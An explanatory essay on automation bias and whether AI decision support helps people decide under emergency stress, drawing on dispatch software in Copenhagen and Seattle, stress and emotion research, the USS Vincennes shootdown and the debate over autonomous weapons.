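# Automation bias and AI decision support in high-stress emergencies: does lacking emotion help?

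## What is the case for AI advice in emergencies, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline pilots, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors, soldiers, drivers and emergency call handlers. People in emergencies make decisions while afraid, rushed and overloaded, and one argument for giving them AI advice is that a computer does not panic. How much this helps depends on how people in that state use the advice.

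Suppose a woman in Copenhagen calls 112, the emergency number, and says that her husband has collapsed in the kitchen and his breathing sounds wrong. The dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, cannot see him and has to work out from her words whether his heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher must tell her to start pressing on his chest right away. *DispatchMAS*, a 2026 paper on emergency dispatch, says that ambiguous descriptions of symptoms, language differences, heavy mental load and the caller's distress can all impair a dispatcher's judgement. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, estimates that up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call.

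*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes software that ran alongside the Copenhagen calls from September 2018 to December 2019. For every second of conversation, the software computed the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but those who heeded it had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the alert came without reasons, so dispatchers could not tell which words had set it off. This kind of software is called decision support because it gives information, a warning or a recommendation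 to a person who makes the decision.

Across 169,049 calls, the software flagged 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But it also produced many false alarms, because under 1% of calls concern an arrest and it flagged 2.6% of the others. At those rates, 100,000 calls would include about 660 arrests. The software would flag about 560 of them and raise roughly 2,600 false alerts, so only about 18 in 100 alerts would be real. When dispatchers themselves judged that a call concerned an arrest, they were right 56 times in 100.

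A dispatcher can go wrong when the software misses a cardiac arrest or when it raises a false alert. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. The software raises no alert for 15 arrests in 100, and a dispatcher who has come to treat a blank screen as reassurance may stop asking about the patient's breathing. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, an alert appears and the caller mentions that her husband is now sitting up and complaining, but the dispatcher sends the physician anyway. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka includes two different lapses under commission errors: some people never check the other evidence, while others see that it contradicts the machine and still follow the machine. A reminder to check other evidence might help the first group but would probably do little for the second.

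Overreliance means accepting machine advice when it is wrong, whereas automation bias concerns how the person came to accept it. Either can occur without the other. A dispatcher who obeys every alert without attending to the caller shows automation bias even on calls where the alert is right. A dispatcher who weighs everything carefully and still believes a false alert has over-relied, but not through automation bias. Researchers who count only errors will therefore miss automation bias when the machine is right.

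People also err by trusting machine advice too little. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that one would accept from a person, even when the advice is right. Ignored alerts are evidence of aversion only if a dispatcher would have been more likely to heed the same warning from a colleague. If four in five alerts are false, the dispatcher has decent grounds for ignoring some of them, and would soon learn to discount a colleague with the same record.

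Human oversight is the safeguard against a bad alert leading to a bad outcome. It means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an automated system, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. The Copenhagen dispatcher could easily override the alert, but questioning it was harder because it came with no reasons.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from Corti, a Danish company, processes all of Seattle's medical calls to 911 and shows dispatchers pop-up prompts to divert some callers to a nurse line. Fire officials told Beekman that dispatchers keep "ultimate authority" and that nobody penalises them for ignoring a prompt. A wrong prompt can leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting, possibly for hours, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen sends an ambulance unnecessarily. Seattle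 does not track those waits. In KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), the fire chief confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision and acknowledged a gap in oversight. Dispatchers who never find out how diverted callers fared are less able to judge when to reject a prompt.

### Where the term came from, and how complacency differs

By the early 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting faults. The aviation industry had pushed for automation largely because investigators attributed so many accidents to human error. The case for AI advice in emergencies now rests on similar reasoning. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the new aids would also create errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used the term "automation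 bias" in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. A later paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues on pilots in computerised cockpits defined the bias as the errors that follow when a machine's prompts become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software rather than aviation, quotes a version of that definition.

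The definition doesn't include stress. People are tempted to take the shortcut on a quiet flight too, because the machine is usually right. "Bias" may be a slightly unfair word, because if an aid is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes time, following it unchecked can be a sensible policy, though it fails in the one case where the aid is wrong.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that the person trusts to work. The Copenhagen software shows how this differs from automation bias, because it was often down and processed only about three quarters of the calls that came in during the study period. Dispatchers did not know whether it was running unless an alert appeared. A supervisor responsible for checking that the software was up would show complacency if they were busy with other things and missed an outage. A dispatcher who took the blank screen during that outage as a sign that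 the patient's heart was beating, and asked fewer questions, would make an omission error through automation bias, because they let the missing output replace evidence about the patient.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. An observer who sees only that a pilot missed a fault often cannot tell which one was responsible. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research that had mostly treated them as separate topics and proposed a single model for both. They argue that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* also treats the two as related, because both result in a lack of monitoring and inattention is central to each.

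### Stress, time pressure and workload

"Under stress" covers at least three conditions, and studies often mix them. Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a threat or demand that may exceed one's resources. Time pressure means having less time than the decision would normally take, with or without fear. Workload is the mental effort that a person's tasks demand at a given moment. A radiologist with a long queue of scans may be hurried but calm, while a hiker stuck on a ledge overnight may be terrified but have hours to decide what to do. A dispatcher on a cardiac arrest call quite possibly experiences all three at once, which is part of why people treat them as one condition.

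Stone, Jessup and colleagues (2022), in *Design Thinking Framework for Integration of Transparency Measures in Time-Critical Decision Support*, link automation bias to both high workload and complex, time-critical situations. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, are more careful, listing time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress as separate factors that might each increase or reduce automation bias.

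The distinction matters for reading experiments because giving a volunteer ten seconds to answer is much easier, and more ethical, than making the volunteer fear for someone's life. Results about deadlines may carry over to fear, but researchers would need to show that they do, because a person with too little time to check an alert and a person too frightened to think about it could respond in opposite ways.

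### The argument in four premises

The case for AI advice in emergencies needs four claims:

1. Stress makes human decisions worse.
2. The AI's output does not worsen with stress.
3. The AI is accurate enough on the task.
4. A stressed person can use its advice well.

If all four premises hold, AI advice should improve emergency decisions, and it should help most where stress impairs them most. A machine's lack of emotion supports only premise 2.

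Premise 2 is plausible, since the Copenhagen software applied the same calculation to the first call of a night shift as to the last. But a caller's panic still affects the software's input, because it changes what the caller says and how clearly. Hildt notes that the system had limitations with callers who had accents or dialects or did not speak Danish, and screaming might well cause similar trouble. Early in a call, the software also had fewer words to go on, as did the dispatcher. The fact that the software feels no stress therefore does not show that its output is unaffected by the caller's stress.

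Even if premise 2 is true, very little follows from it, because performance can be unaffected by stress and still be poor. A program that never raises an alert is unaffected by stress, but it misses every cardiac arrest. If dispatchers are right 90% of the time when calm and 80% when stressed, a program that is right 75% of the time in all conditions is less accurate than even stressed dispatchers. The argument needs premise 3 to rule this out.

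Even an accurate program can fail to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stressed dispatchers face 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and would get 800 right alone, while the software gets 850 right. They disagree on 150: the software is right on 100 of these and the dispatcher on 50. Let *r* be the share of the 100 in which the dispatcher switches to the software's correct answer, and *w* the share of the 50 in which the dispatcher switches to its wrong one. If dispatchers keep their answer wherever the software agrees with it, the number of right decisions with advice is

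800 + 100*r* − 50*w*.

A dispatcher who could always tell good advice from bad would reach 900, and one who ignored the software would stay at 800. One who took a fifth of the good corrections and four fifths of the bad ones would end up at 780, worse than with no software, even though the adviser is calmer and more accurate than the dispatcher. Algorithm aversion lowers *r*, and *w* measures overreliance. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that, under stress, *r* stays high enough and *w* low enough for the advice to help.

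A defender of AI advice could propose that dispatchers always follow the software. In theory, this would secure the 850 decisions, but it would give up the further 50 that a discerning person could save and make the dispatcher's authority to override a formality. It would also treat all errors as equally serious, though a missed cardiac arrest is plainly worse than a wasted ambulance trip. Anyone who adopts the policy needs to be very sure of premise 3.

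The evidence so far gives little basis for that confidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven of them built a model and tested it on past records, but none of those eleven tested it independently on data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials, including the Copenhagen trial, where the alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. Most of the research therefore provides rather weak evidence on premise 3, and much less of it addresses premise 4.

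Some emergency services are already using or considering AI, though this question remains open. In a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, where human panic is hardly a reason to use AI. But the Seattle fire department's medical director has already called for live prompts on more serious calls.

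Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Deciding whether to believe an alert is itself a decision, and the person on the 112 call makes it under the same stress. The more stress harms judgement, the stronger the reason to want advice, but also the stronger the reason to doubt that people will use it well. The premises may still be compatible, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and stress might impair the finding but leave the checking mostly intact. Whether it does depends on which parts of a decision stress damages.

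## How does stress change the decisions people make in emergencies?

A person making a decision in an emergency has to notice the relevant facts, hold them in mind, think of a response and check that it would work. Psychologists have proposed ways that stress could interfere with each step, though some of the changes it causes can also help.

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that emotional arousal narrows attention, so that a person uses fewer cues (pieces of information that could guide action). The first cues they stop using are those furthest from their focus. On a simple task most of these are distractions, and ignoring them can improve performance, but on a complex task some of them matter. A dispatcher intent on calming a screaming caller might miss the sound of the caller's husband breathing in the background, which may be the most useful evidence in the call.

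Stress may also make people choose too soon. Giora Keinan's 1987 study had 101 undergraduates solve decision problems on a computer, some of them under stress. The stressed students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. There was no time limit, so the hurry came from the stress.

Whether such haste is a mistake depends on the task. In a later, more realistic exercise, volunteers who used the hurried, disorganised style did better than those who worked through the options methodically. Someone with twenty seconds to act may not have time to work through them all.

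A third mechanism involves working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind and use them. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), which pooled earlier experiments, found that stress impaired both working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Stress may therefore make it harder to check an answer as well as to find one. To check an alert, a dispatcher has to remember what the caller has said, compare it with the alert and be willing to drop a first impression.

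Organisations may become more rigid in a similar way. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that a threatened organisation takes in less information, moves control to the top and falls back on familiar routines, a pattern they called threat rigidity. They thought this could work well against a familiar threat. A hospital that follows its usual drill and sends every decision to one senior doctor may cope with a bus crash but do badly with a chemical leak that nobody has trained for.

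### The size of the effect

In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand published a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments that put people under stress and then had them make decisions with uncertain outcomes. It covered 32 data sets and 1,829 participants. Overall, stressed participants made more disadvantageous, reward-seeking or risky choices, with an effect size *d* of 0.17, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed participant would make worse or riskier choices than a randomly chosen calm one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

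The size of the effect depended on the task. In tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy, *d* was 0.26, but in the others it was 0.01, effectively zero. The effect also varied with the kind of stress. Psychological stressors, such as giving a speech to an unfriendly panel, had an effect of 0.19. Physical stressors, such as holding a hand in ice water, had an effect of 0.09, which could have been due to chance.

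Other pooled results make it harder to say that stress changes decisions in any one direction. Across 68 samples with 9,544 participants, fear and anxiety were associated with less risk-taking (a correlation of 0.22), although the results varied a lot. This need not contradict Starcke and Brand, since a person who has just given an awkward speech is more embarrassed than afraid. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies of choices between a small sum now and a larger one later. It found no effect of stress on these choices, despite the common belief that stressed people take whatever is immediately on offer.

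None of these experiments involved anything like an emergency. Real danger is presumably more stressful than giving a speech, which suggests that stress has larger effects in emergencies than in the laboratory. But the volunteers were doing unfamiliar tasks, whereas people who handle emergencies for a living have practised theirs, which may reduce the effects.

### Paramedics, police and surgeons

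*Paramedic performance in calculating drug dosages following stressful scenarios* (2005), by Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues, tested dosage calculation, which depends heavily on working memory. Thirty paramedics calculated drug doses in a quiet classroom, and comparable doses immediately after treating a simulated patient in a demanding scenario. They scored 58% in the classroom and 43% after the scenario. Neither experience nor level of training predicted whose scores fell the most.

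A fall of 15 points is large, and in a real emergency it could kill somebody. BestBETs, a collection of evidence summaries for emergency clinicians, notes that all the paramedics came from one service and calculated doses after the stressful event instead of during it. It also cites a survey in which 109 paramedics in North Carolina averaged 51% on a dosage test taken outside an emergency. The calm scores are arguably more alarming than the stressed ones. Paramedics in LeBlanc's experiment scored 43% after stress but only 58% in a classroom, so a reliable dose calculator would be worth having even if stress did no damage.

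Such a tool might also reduce stress. In *Impact of a Mobile App on Paramedics’ Perceived and Physiologic Stress Response*, a randomised trial, paramedics prepared emergency drugs for a simulated child in cardiac arrest. Preparing the drugs raised everyone's stress, but paramedics using an app designed for the task reported 27% less stress than those using conventional methods.

More practised skills seem to hold up better under stress. In *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012) had 22 advanced paramedics treat a mannequin with chest pain, once in calm conditions and once with blaring alarms, constant radio traffic and an actor who played the patient's distressed partner and challenged their decisions. Expert raters gave the paramedics lower overall marks in the stressful version, but their scores on a checklist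 of specific actions did not differ significantly. After the stressful version, they recorded more things in the patient's notes that had never happened, but did not leave out more things that had.

Regehr and LeBlanc (2017), in *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers*, reviewed that experiment with three others and found a similar pattern among 113 police call handlers. After a simulated emergency call with strong emotional content, the handlers were slower and less accurate on a test in which they had to ignore a word's meaning and report the size of its lettering. Their spelling and recall of the police alphabet did not suffer. The emotional call always came second, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

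Another of the four experiments had the opposite result. Eighty-four police recruits entered a simulated house where a violent man blocked the way to an unconscious woman. How anxious the recruits said they felt had no relation to how well they did, and those with higher levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did slightly better. The correlation was under 0.2, so I would not conclude much from it, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more stress leads to worse decisions.

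The most surprising result comes from surgeons operating on real patients. *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025) followed 793 operations by 38 surgeons in Lyon, who wore heart monitors. When a surgeon's heartbeat showed more stress than usual in the first five minutes, the odds of a major complication were 37% lower, with a plausible range of 2% to 59%. The stress was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the reduction, and the monitors may have picked up concentration. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem to exceed their resources. An experienced surgeon starting an operation is probably in a challenge state.

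Physical and self-reported measures of stress don't always match. Queirolo, Mormando and colleagues (2026), in *From stress to success*, studied 30 emergency residents resuscitating a mannequin. The residents' average heart rate rose from 80 to 96 beats a minute, but their ratings of stress and anxiety did not change significantly between the start and the end. Chest compressions are also exercise, which raises heart rate even in people who are calm.

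### Deadlines

The effects of time pressure depend on the task. In Monick and Zhang's *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia read written cases, one of which suggested a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some physicians read a version that opened with the textbook warning signs in textbook language, while others read the same facts scattered through the text in plainer words. Some also had a 62-second countdown. Each physician then listed the three most likely diagnoses.

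The wording changed how often the physicians listed the clot (*P* = .01), but the countdown had no statistically significant effect (*P* = .09). Among the 32 who listed it, those with the countdown were more likely to put it first, though the group is too small to estimate the size of that effect reliably. Monick and Zhang cite two earlier experiments in which doctors told to be quick were as accurate as doctors told to be thorough, and another in which time pressure impaired diagnosis. Their own experiment had only 39 physicians, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm from the countdown.

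Deadlines did more damage when people had to find and read something new. van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, gave 16 clinical questions to 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. The participants first answered from their own knowledge, then answered again with a search engine for medical papers and a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. After each question they rated whether they had had enough time, and van der Vegt and colleagues used those ratings to sort the answers:

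| Time pressure, as rated | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

The gains of 6% and 32% given in the paper's abstract do not match its results table. People who felt rushed corrected fewer of their wrong answers (a lower *r* in the earlier formula) and abandoned more of their right ones (a higher *w*).

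Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of the questions. Hard questions make people feel rushed and also make wrong answers more likely, so sorting by how rushed they felt probably exaggerates the deadline's effect. An alert also takes far less time to read than a journal article, although checking whether the alert is right can take the same kind of searching.

### Experts who do not compare options

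The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their hardest decisions and found that they mostly didn't compare options. The idea that stress harms decisions by cutting this comparison short assumes that good decision-makers do compare them. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, called the commanders' approach recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind and so has a sense of what matters, what should happen next and what to do. The commander imagines carrying out this first plan and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next plan. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, the commander reconsiders what kind of fire it is.

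On this account, an expert who acts before considering every option skips a step that the job rarely needs. Keinan's students had no similar cases to draw on, so the same behaviour could be an error for them but a skill for a commander. However, Klein's evidence comes from interviews after the event, which show how commanders remember deciding but are a poor way to find out how often their first plan was wrong.

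Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting the errors of intuition, spent several years with Klein trying to pin down their disagreement. In 2009, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed. They would trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the expert has had the long practice and clear feedback needed to learn those regularities. They did not accept an expert's confidence as a substitute for either condition.

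Firefighters often meet both conditions, because they soon see whether their plan worked. Dispatchers are less likely to meet them, because cardiac arrests are rare among their calls and they may never hear what happened to the patient. By this standard, even twenty years of such calls may not make a dispatcher's intuition trustworthy.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that could track many targets at once. The radar data were accurate, but the crew misread them.

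The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran used for civilian and military flights. The ship had one gun out of action and was turning so hard that it heeled over. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, and the system returned a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Airbus was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield, and it stayed aimed there unless someone moved it by hand, so the code may have come from another plane. Someone announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner. At least this part of the story resembles automation bias, since the crew relied on one machine reading instead of checking further.

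Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began reporting that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Three others on watch supported the report, though perhaps not independently. Twenty to thirty seconds after first hearing it, Rogers decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

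Combat stress alone doesn't explain why the Vincennes crew thought the plane was descending. Pentagon sources blamed stress when the findings leaked, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the frigate Montgomery was in the same gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cited officials who said that radars on the Montgomery and another frigate, the Sides, showed the plane flying level or rising. Expectation probably contributed, because intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend and the Vincennes crew already believed they were watching a fighter. Stress may have added to the effect of expectation by making the crew slower to give up that belief.

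Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude mattered much. In an endorsement attached to the investigation, he argued that the plane was flying straight at the ship, had ignored repeated warnings and could still have attacked from its true height. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving, so he had some stake in the matter. Still, he may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, which makes the case better evidence that stressed people can misread correct information from a machine than that the misreading caused the passengers' deaths.

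Crowe did find fault with the displays, because the captain and his senior officers had to look back and forth between screens and vital information did not stand out. He recommended that the Navy consider putting the word "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft on the large screen, so that the crew would not have to work this out during a battle.

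## Do people decide better when they feel less?

Whether people decide better when they feel less depends on the decision. People with damage to brain areas involved in emotion do worse than healthy people at one gambling game and better at another. The argument for an unemotional adviser rests on the assumption that fear mostly does harm, and these patients provide rare evidence of how people decide with less of it.

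### The Iowa Gambling Task

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain above the eyes, often keep their intelligence but make poor decisions in daily life. To find out why, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa used a card game to reproduce the problem in the laboratory.

The player receives a $2,000 loan in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses some on certain cards.

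| Decks | Win on every card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gain |

Nobody tells the players any of this, or that the game ends after 100 cards. A player who took all 100 from A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan, while one who took them all from C and D would gain the same amount.

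Healthy players usually try all the decks and then gradually favour C and D, but the patients kept returning to A and B. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a 1997 experiment in which they also measured how much the players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated after a win or a penalty, but not in anticipation of one. Several patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

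Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Experience links a bodily feeling to an outcome, and the feeling returns when the person considers an option that might lead to that outcome. A bad feeling works as an "alarm bell" and a good one as an incentive. On this account, the patients knew that deck A was bad but had no alarm to push them away from it. If that is right, a person without fear could understand a danger and still fail to avoid it.

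### What the players knew

In the 1997 experiment, feelings seemed to come before knowledge. The researchers interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask players all they knew about what was going on. Players began to favour the good decks before they could say which were good.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague. They had 20 students answer those questions as they played and another 20 answer a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and choose the one deck they would keep. At every interruption, including the first, most of the students with the questionnaire could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Nearly all those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice.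 The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might choose badly because they learn to like a bad deck and then fail to unlearn it. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. Fellows and Farah had tested this explanation by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients then did about as well as healthy players. Players may also sweat before choosing the bad decks because those decks have bigger swings between winning and losing. In another version of the game, where the good decks had the bigger swings, players sweated more before choosing the good ones.

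Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had never required feelings to come before knowledge. It concerned why people fail to act on what they know, as when patients recognised the bad decks and still picked them. That reply seems fair. They also argued that people need a "stop" signal to drop an option that used to pay, and that this signal is itself emotional. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because failing to drop the option would then also count as evidence for it.

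Reviewers still disagree. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects the idea that feedback from the body is important to emotion. An earlier review, *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, reports the defenders' view that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of data support the hypothesis. If the patients' real difficulty is unlearning, the Iowa results provide rather little evidence about whether people need feelings to decide well.

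### A game in which losses mean nothing

Damasio described a patient with ventromedial damage who drove across a patch of ice. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake, pulled gently out of a slide and drove on.

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether lacking fear could help more generally. The researchers gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. In each round, participants could keep the dollar or hand it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin and paid back either nothing or $2.50. Investing returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to invest every time. A participant who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

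| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy participants | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The healthy participants started close to the best policy and became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing a toss. The patients with emotion-related damage kept investing whether they had just won or lost.

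Luck exaggerated the difference in earnings. A participant who invests in a share *p* of the rounds can expect to finish with 20 + 5*p* dollars, which is about $24.20 for the patients with emotion-related damage and $22.90 for the healthy participants. The patients' greater willingness to invest therefore explains about $1.30 of the $2.90 gap, and the rest was luck in the coin tosses. The difference in how often the two groups invested is much larger and does not depend on how the coins fell.

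All 15 of these patients had previously done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, even though they did well in the coin game. One difference is that a loss in the Iowa game is evidence about the deck it came from, whereas a loss in the coin game doesn't change the odds of the next toss. A player who ignores losses therefore misses useful information only in the Iowa game.

The games also differ in whether taking risks is a winning strategy. The patients might have been willing to gamble on anything, which looks wise when the gambles are good. If the coin had returned $1.80 instead of $2.50, investing would have lost money on average, and a group that invested 84% of the time would have finished last. Similarly, when Starcke and Brand pooled experiments on stress, they found that stress made choices worse mainly in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy.

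Shiv and colleagues pointed to a third difference. Their participants knew the odds, while Iowa players have to discover them, and the brain may handle the two kinds of decision differently. Because the games differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A game with known odds in which boldness loses money would help separate the effects of these differences.

Bechara and colleagues report that patients with ventromedial damage abandon a bad deck after a penalty, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that these patients feel losses less. An analysis that Bechara and colleagues cite found that the patients' choices in the Iowa game depended on the most recent outcome. In the coin game, the most recent outcome had almost no effect on their choices.

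Loewenstein, one of the researchers, told Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?* that the stock market pays people for taking risks, but that in other situations the same habit can make them lose their job and family. Most emergencies are more like the Iowa game than the coin game in at least one respect. Nobody tells a fire commander the odds, and an unexpected setback may mean that the plan is wrong. The driver on the ice had an unusually clear problem and already knew how to solve it.

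### Which feelings carry information

Psychologists distinguish integral emotion, which arises from the decision at hand, from incidental emotion, which a person brings to it from somewhere else. A firefighter's fear when a ceiling sags is integral, and it may alert the firefighter to the danger before they can explain it. Anger left over from an argument at breakfast is incidental, because it has nothing to do with the ceiling. An adviser that felt neither would have the advantage of not being swayed by incidental emotion, but it would need some other way to detect and weigh the danger.

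Integral emotions are not always useful. Healthy participants who held back after losing a coin toss were probably reacting to the game itself, so their emotion was integral, but it gave them no information about the next toss. Fear is informative only when its cause predicts what will happen next.

Research on investors is similarly mixed. *Influence of Affect on Beliefs, Preferences and Financial Decisions* found that excitement led people to take more risks and be more confident in their ability to judge investments, while anxiety had the opposite effects. People also ignored information that contradicted their earlier choices, which kept them feeling good. *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, an editorial, summarises a trading simulation by Hinvest and colleagues that measured emotion through the skin, as the Iowa researchers had. Whether emotion helped the traders depended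 on how the market behaved.

People can also take emotions into account without feeling them at the moment of choice. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, call these expected emotions, such as the regret an investor predicts if a share price falls. Software can similarly take the harm of a mistake into account if its designers give that mistake a heavy penalty. The team behind the Copenhagen dispatch software had to choose an alert threshold, and a lower one would have caught more cardiac arrests but caused more false alarms. Software can therefore act cautiously without feeling fear, but someone has to decide how cautious it should be.

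Emotional neutrality in a machine is best defined narrowly, as output that does not change with emotional content irrelevant to the decision. Suppose dispatch software raises its estimate of a cardiac arrest when a caller sounds terrified. The software is still neutral if terrified callers really are more likely to be describing an arrest, because their fear is then relevant evidence. Otherwise, the caller's fear is biasing the estimate and the software is not neutral.

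### Fear, anger and compassion in war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for years that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do. International humanitarian law, which limits violence in war, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Arkin (2014) believed that unmanned weapons could reduce atrocities without having a human's full moral faculties, though it was not yet known how well they would follow the law.

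Part of the argument concerns self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is a farmer or a bomber may die by waiting to find out. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot doesn't need what Arkin calls a "shoot first, ask-questions later" approach. He adds that designers can build robots without anger, frustration or the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement.

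Being free of fear and having nobody on board are different advantages, as the Vincennes case shows. Captain Rogers believed that an attacker was closing on his ship. An uncrewed ship could have let the aircraft come closer and risked only hardware. A captain incapable of fear would still have had a crew to protect, and therefore a reason to fire early. Much of the benefit in Arkin's argument therefore comes from having nobody on board. Decision support does not provide that benefit, because the person receiving the advice is still in danger.

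Arkin limits his proposal to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. He says he is against killing in all its forms and calls the current level of civilian casualties unacceptable. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) also suggests that teams of soldiers and autonomous systems could monitor the conduct of all sides.

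Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings and deliberate cruelty, but argues that they also produce empathy and caution, which restrain violence when the legal rules are hard to apply. For example, a soldier might hold fire because someone who may be carrying a rifle looks about fifteen. Wilson doubts that an algorithm could ever reproduce such inhibitions.

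A robot might not need the inhibition if it reliably held fire in the same cases. To learn whether removing emotion would save lives, researchers would have to compare the killings that anger and fear cause with those that compassion prevents. There is more evidence of the killings that happen, because a massacre leaves bodies and witnesses, while a soldier's decision not to shoot usually leaves no record.

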